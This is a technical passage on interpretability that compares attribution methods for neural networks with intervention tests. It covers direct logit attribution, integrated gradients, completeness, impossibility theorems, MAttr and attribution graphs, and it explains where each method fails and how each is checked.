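Two studies from 2026 compared attributions with interventions and reached nearly opposite results. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model outputs a single number, so Nadaf splits that number, instead of a logit, among components. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied how language models reason about everyday situations, such as whether soup on a table gets warmer when someone turns on the stove.

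| | Nadaf | Studdiford and Lupyan |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two reward models with 8 billion parameters | Language models, mainly gemma-4-12b |
| Output | Reward score | Logit of the right answer minus the wrong one |
| Components | 64 whole attention and MLP layers | Single attention heads |
| Intervention | Swap in the layer's output on a worse answer | Remove the head |
| Texts | One pair of answers for each of three qualities | Hundreds of short scenarios |
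| Agreement with attribution | Average rank correlation of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other | "Very strong" |

In the reward models, the largest attributions and the largest intervention effects were at opposite ends of the network. For one pair of answers, the last MLP layer had the largest attribution, 5.60, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP layer's output had the largest effect, 30.31.

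The first layer's large effect is expected, because every later layer depends on it and the swap replaced its output at every position with its output on a different text. The effect, 30.31, is also several times the average reward difference between the better and worse answers, 6.4, so the altered run probably didn't resemble a normal run on either answer.

Nadaf attributes the small effects of late layers to redundancy, meaning that other paths compensate. That can't explain the last MLP layer, because only the normalisation and the readout come after it. The layer may have contributed about the same amount to both answers' scores. Swapping one output for the other would then change little, even if the layer supplied a large share of each score.

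Nadaf's correlations also come from only three pairs of answers, and they vary with the type of correlation used. A rank correlation counts all 64 layers equally, while an ordinary (Pearson) correlation depends heavily on the few largest values. For one pair in the second model, the rank correlation was 0.13 and the Pearson correlation was 0.42.

Studdiford and Lupyan's test was more favourable to attribution. They used a logit difference, which reduces the effect of normalisation, and compared single heads, most of which probably have little influence on other components. They also used Pearson correlations, which can be high even if attribution gets only a few important heads right. Their appendix doesn't specify how they removed the heads in this comparison. Based on this result, they used attribution as a shortcut when they extended their analysis to 15 models.

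A strong correlation doesn't mean that the shares have the right size, either. If the effect of removing each head were exactly half its share, the correlation would still be 1. Studdiford and Lupyan's result is therefore compatible with Oskin's finding that about half of the expected drop was missing. Attribution can also be wrong about a particular head despite a strong correlation, as it was for the Phi-4 head with a share of 2.89 and a removal effect of 0.46.

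Direct logit attribution can also be confused with a different method of the same name. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) uses the name for replacing one component at a time and measuring the change in the logit, which is a total effect. The paper reports that this method did badly at finding circuits in a model that writes mathematical formulas, but that result isn't evidence about the projection method. The components studied were in the model's encoder, which affects the logits only through a separate decoder, so projecting those components' outputs onto a token's direction wouldn't have made sense.

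### Choosing between direct contribution and total effect

Defenders of direct logit attribution usually argue that it measures something different from removal. In the opening example, head A does write 3 towards the token, as attribution shows, even though removal shows that the output doesn't depend on the head. The mistake is to read 3 as the amount the logit would fall without head A. Nadaf makes a similar point about the reward models and recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims.

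The direct contribution is the right measure of which components wrote the answer into the final vector. It can show, for example, that a wrong token gained its lead in the last few layers. It is also a quick way to choose which components to test. For one pair of answers in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Nadaf's attribution took about 10 seconds, whereas patching all 64 layers took about half an hour. The direct contribution is a poor guide to early components, which mostly work by supplying information to later ones.

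We need the total effect to predict what happens when someone deletes or edits a component, or to claim that the model depends on it. But a total effect of zero doesn't show that a component is idle. In the backup case, head A supplies 3 of the 4 logits in every normal run, and removing it has no effect only because head B then supplies those logits instead. Rushing and Nanda note that it is unclear what the "true effect" of such a component is. Removing several components together can help, as can reporting results for more than one replacement value.

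Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits, which only require deciding whether a component belongs. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a search still finds them even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline components could still be misclassified.

Searching for components that are enough to produce a prediction gives yet another result. Oskin looked for small sets that still produce the same token when every other component at that position outputs zero, and the typical set had only eight components. The eight components with the largest shares produced the same token on just 7% of predictions, probably because many of them need input from components that the test had switched off. More than one set can also work for the same prediction. When Oskin started the search from random components instead of the highest-ranked ones, it usually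 still found a working set, and in about a fifth of cases the two sets had no component in common.

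## What adding up to the total does and does not show

Completeness imposes one equation, that the shares add up to the total. If a method splits a logit among nine words, we can choose eight of the shares freely and set the ninth to the remainder. In general, $n$ shares with a fixed total leave $n-1$ free choices, so a split of GPT-2 Small's logit among its 157 components leaves 156.

Methods that reconstruct a whole vector have the same problem. Golden's detached Jacobian, with one matrix per input token, reproduces the model's final vector almost perfectly. But for any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix

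$$J = \frac{y\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2} + N$$

satisfies $Jx=y$ as long as $Nx=0$, and infinitely many matrices $N$ meet that condition if $x$ has at least two entries. For $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$, the rows $(1,2)$, $(5,0)$ and $(-1,3)$ all work. They credit the two entries with 1 and 4, with 5 and 0, or with −1 and 6.

With $N=0$, the formula doesn't use the model's weights. In a text with many tokens, we could apply it to the first token and give every other token a matrix of zeros. These matrices would reconstruct the output up to rounding error but attribute all of it to the first token. A small reconstruction error can therefore rule out a bug in the arithmetic, but we can't use it to tell Golden's matrices from fake ones.

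Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other smooth path between these two points gives shares with the same sum. For the product $x_1x_2$, the curve $x_2=x_1^k$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $x_1$ a share of $1/(k+1)$ and $x_2$ the rest. The straight line ($k=1$) gives half to each, while $k=9$ gives 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to build in causal relations among the inputs. Suppose a model's output is $x_2$, and in the world $x_2$ equals $2x_1$ plus an unexplained remainder. The input is $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, and the baseline is zero. The straight-line path gives all 3 units to $x_2$, because the output depends on nothing else. The causal version gives 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both splits add up to exactly 3. The straight-line split is better for finding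 out which input the model uses, and the causal split is better for finding out what drives the prediction in the world, such as which gene regulates the others.

### Questions that an attribution can't answer

Some further principle might pick out the right split. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear here if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of one input each, it gives each input the same share it would give for that input's function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

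Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when one input moves slightly. There are two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, and the user has to choose between them from the attribution alone. Call the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour the specificity, and the worst-case probability of recognising the second the sensitivity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

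A coin toss that ignores the attribution already reaches 1.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that, for any behaviour near the input, the class of possible models contains models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

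We can see why with a single input. Completeness then forces the attribution to be $f(x)-f(0)$ if the baseline is 0, and this number contains no information about the slope at $x$. Here are four functions at the input $x=2$:

| | Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 3 | Attribution | Change in output from 2 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | 2 | +0.1 |
| B | $3x$ | $4-x$ | 2 | −0.1 |
| C | $2x$ | $2$ | 2 | 0 |
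| D | $2-x$ | $x$ | 0 | +0.1 |

Functions A, B and C have the same attribution, but near the input one rises, one falls and one is flat. Functions A and D are identical near the input, yet D has an attribution of zero. The general proof shows in the same way that, for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour and that number as its attribution.

Even in very simple models, the sign of an attribution can disagree with the sign of the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the signs disagree 25% to 50% of the time if $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline. That condition alone isn't enough, because if $n=2$ and the baseline is the single point 0.866, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The result holds if the baseline values also average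 zero.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions could still work well on networks that people train in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five with tables of features and three with images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was perhaps too hard, since it treated single pixels as features.

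#### What the theorem leaves standing

For linear models, the usual attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly. Gradients answer questions about sufficiently small changes in any smooth model. We can also skip attribution and query the model. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, and we want to detect whether it changes by $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random queries, Bilodeau and colleagues obtain a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

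$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%, but the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features. Checking ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000.

The theorem also matters less for deleting words than for small changes. It concerns a neighbourhood that excludes the baseline, and deletion leaves that neighbourhood if it means moving an input all the way to the baseline. With one input, the attribution $f(x)-f(0)$ is exactly the effect of that move. With several inputs, interactions again mean that the attribution may not equal the effect, but it may still be a decent guide. This is consistent with the results of Jantsch and colleagues, where integrated gradients beat a random order when token embeddings were replaced with zeros.

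The theorem also does not directly cover methods such as REAT or direct logit attribution, because it applies to methods whose shares depend only on the function a model computes. REAT uses hidden states and gates, so it can give different shares for two networks that compute the same function. The counting argument still applies to these methods, but the evidence that they fail comes from experiments.

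### Uses of a correct sum

A wrong total is more informative than a correct one. In direct logit attribution, a wrong total can reveal a missing layer or bias term. The total stays correct despite some errors, such as swapping the labels of two attention heads, so the check misses them.

Completeness also puts all the shares on one scale. We can compare a head's 1.5 logits with an MLP layer's 3, or say that the head supplied a quarter of a total of 6. These fractions become hard to interpret when large contributions cancel, because a single share can then exceed the total.

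An additive split lets us group contributions. A layer's share is the sum of its heads' shares, and the other layers' shares stay the same whether or not we list the heads separately. But grouping can hide cancellation. For example, a layer whose two heads have shares of 3 and −3 has a share of 0.

### Ranking components without a sum

If we only want to know which components matter most, we don't need any of this. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give up completeness and train a ranking directly. Their method, MAttr, gives each component a score $s_i$, starting at zero. Each training step picks a random budget $k$ and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

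$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k), \qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=k$$

The constant $c_k$ is the value that makes the weights add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of $k = 1$ gives weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of $k = 2$ gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29.

MAttr then runs the model with each component's output blended with its output on a contrasting prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the component's normal output, and a weight of 0 replaces it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still favors the original answer. Because the budget keeps changing, one ranking has to work for both small and large sets of components. The small sets fit inside the large ones like Russian dolls, which explains the name.

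The sum of the scores is meaningless, because adding 10 to each of the three scores above changes their sum from 0 to 30 but lowers $c_k$ by 10 and leaves the weights the same. MAttr also isn't linear, because a component on its own always gets a weight equal to the budget, so its score stays at zero.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues show that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients minus their average, with more weight on the middle of the path. Further training can correct the ranking by testing components while others are partly replaced.

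Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to MAttr, and that the method follows Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to optimise for a specific task. Both points are fair, but the fact that the theorem doesn't apply isn't evidence of accuracy, since random scores are neither complete nor linear either.

The evidence comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well small sets of components or connections preserve a model's behaviour. It covers four language models and tasks such as arithmetic and indirect object identification. MAttr scored 5.6 for connections, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

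That gap is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark replaces everything outside the chosen set and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to the wrong one. A score of 1 means this preference is as strong as in the full model, so MAttr's average of 5.6 means the preference is far stronger with its sets than in the full model. MAttr also trains on this quantity. It's good at finding components that push towards the right answer, but a set that faithfully reproduced the model's behaviour would score about 1.

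Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and that large sets dominate it. They add a measure that counts how often the right answer still wins and gives more weight to small sets. On this measure, MAttr beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and falls slightly behind for others, though a version that trains more often on small budgets comes out ahead.

MAttr gives up completeness to produce a ranking that suits a chosen objective. The ranking doesn't show how many logits a component supplied, and MAttr learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain individual predictions.

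### Error terms in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs keep the exact sum by adding a term for whatever the explanation misses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them to show how a language model gets from a prompt to an output. It replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layers' outputs using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is easier to interpret than a neuron because it often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word or topic.

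When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scales. The corrected model then matches the original on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms.

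The error terms make the contributions add up to the total however bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP layer contributes 4 to a later feature. A good transcoder might split this into 2.5 from one feature, 0.7 from another and 0.8 from the error term. With a broken transcoder that always outputs zero, the error term would be the whole 4, and the sum would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues point out that matching outputs don't guarantee that the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original. They test that separately by changing features and checking whether the effects agree with the graph.

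#### Two separate checks in DifFRACT

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns noise into an image in four steps. FLUX.1[schnell] isn't a language model, but the paper reports the sum and the causal test separately, which makes it easy to see how they differ. The model processes image patches and prompt tokens in two streams, and each graph explains the input to one feature in one of the streams.

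Before any simplification, the contributions sum exactly to that input minus a constant. In practice, Mazur and colleagues drop very small contributions, which leaves an average error of 7.9% for image features and 5.1% for text features. Pruning the graphs to a readable size raises the errors to 12.4% and 9.1%. In the pruned graphs, the total divides up as follows:

| Average share of the total (%) | Image features | Text features |
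|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 46.1 | 84.1 |
| Error terms | 30.1 | 3.5 |
| Input embeddings | 11.9 | 5.9 |
| Dropped as too small | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Removed by pruning | 4.4 | 5.8 |

The error terms include features that the search found but didn't trace further. Less than half of a typical image feature's input comes from features that the graph explains, so the near-exact sum makes the explanation look more complete than it is.

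For the causal test, Mazur and colleagues took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs. They removed each feature in turn from the original model, reran the model, and measured the change in the other 29. They compared these changes with the influence the graph predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for image graphs and 0.55 for text graphs. They compare the 0.68 with the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues reported for a language model, but note that the two tests aren't identical.

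The two checks rank the streams in opposite orders. Text graphs have smaller errors in the sum and leave much less to error terms, but they predict the effects of removal less accurately. One possible reason is that the graphs hold attention fixed, while the original model recomputes it after each removal. Mazur and colleagues found that the text graphs predicted the strongest effects well but were mostly inaccurate about the weaker ones.

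Even the better correlation doesn't test the sign or size of an effect, because the predictions are absolute values without units. The graphs also came from the paper's own case studies, not a random sample.

Mazur and colleagues ran a more practical test with prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to draw in red. They suppressed a "red" feature along with three others. The model produced the requested colour 82.1% of the time when they chose the three from an attribution graph, and 76.7% of the time when they chose features that tend to be active together with the "red" feature. That difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the features from the graph ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%, so the graph seems to help mainly by avoiding side effects.

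### Testing the shares themselves

Because exact splits are easy to make, a random one is a useful control. We can draw a random number for each word, shift them all by the same amount so that they add up to the logit, and test them the same way as the real method. A more demanding control would keep some of the method's structure, for example by replacing REAT's true gates with made-up ones that favour later words. If the made-up gates did as well on sentences with "but", we would have little reason to credit the true gates for REAT's results.

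**Removal** tests whether a share matches the total effect of taking out a word or component. Ideally we would compare signs and sizes as well as rankings. The main weakness is self-repair, which can hide a component's role. Removal can also put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Removing components in groups helps to reveal backups, but testing every combination of GPT-2 Small's 157 components would take about $2\times10^{47}$ runs. Researchers therefore have to choose which groups to test, and may miss the ones that matter.

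**Replacement** swaps in a value from another prompt, which usually keeps the component's output more realistic. But it measures only what differs between the two prompts, which may be why it missed the last MLP layer in Nadaf's reward model. Using several replacement prompts makes the result depend less on one comparison, but a component that does the same thing on all of them will still show no effect.

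Testing attributions against a known mechanism avoids having to interpret an experiment on a trained network. Michiels and colleagues generated data from known causal equations and calculated the true effect of setting each input to its baseline. They compared only rankings, because true effects needn't add up to the output. Their causal version of integrated gradients matched the true rankings best, though a much slower method based on Shapley values did about as well. However, they gave both methods the true equations and used them to explain a linear regression, the easiest case. Circuits traced by hand in real language models are a more realistic standard, but researchers find them through removal and replacement experiments, so they share the weaknesses of those tests.

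Knowing a mechanism completely doesn't always determine how to divide its output among its parts. In the first section's example, $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, we can predict the effect of any change to the factors, but there is still no uniquely correct way to divide the 0.4 between them.
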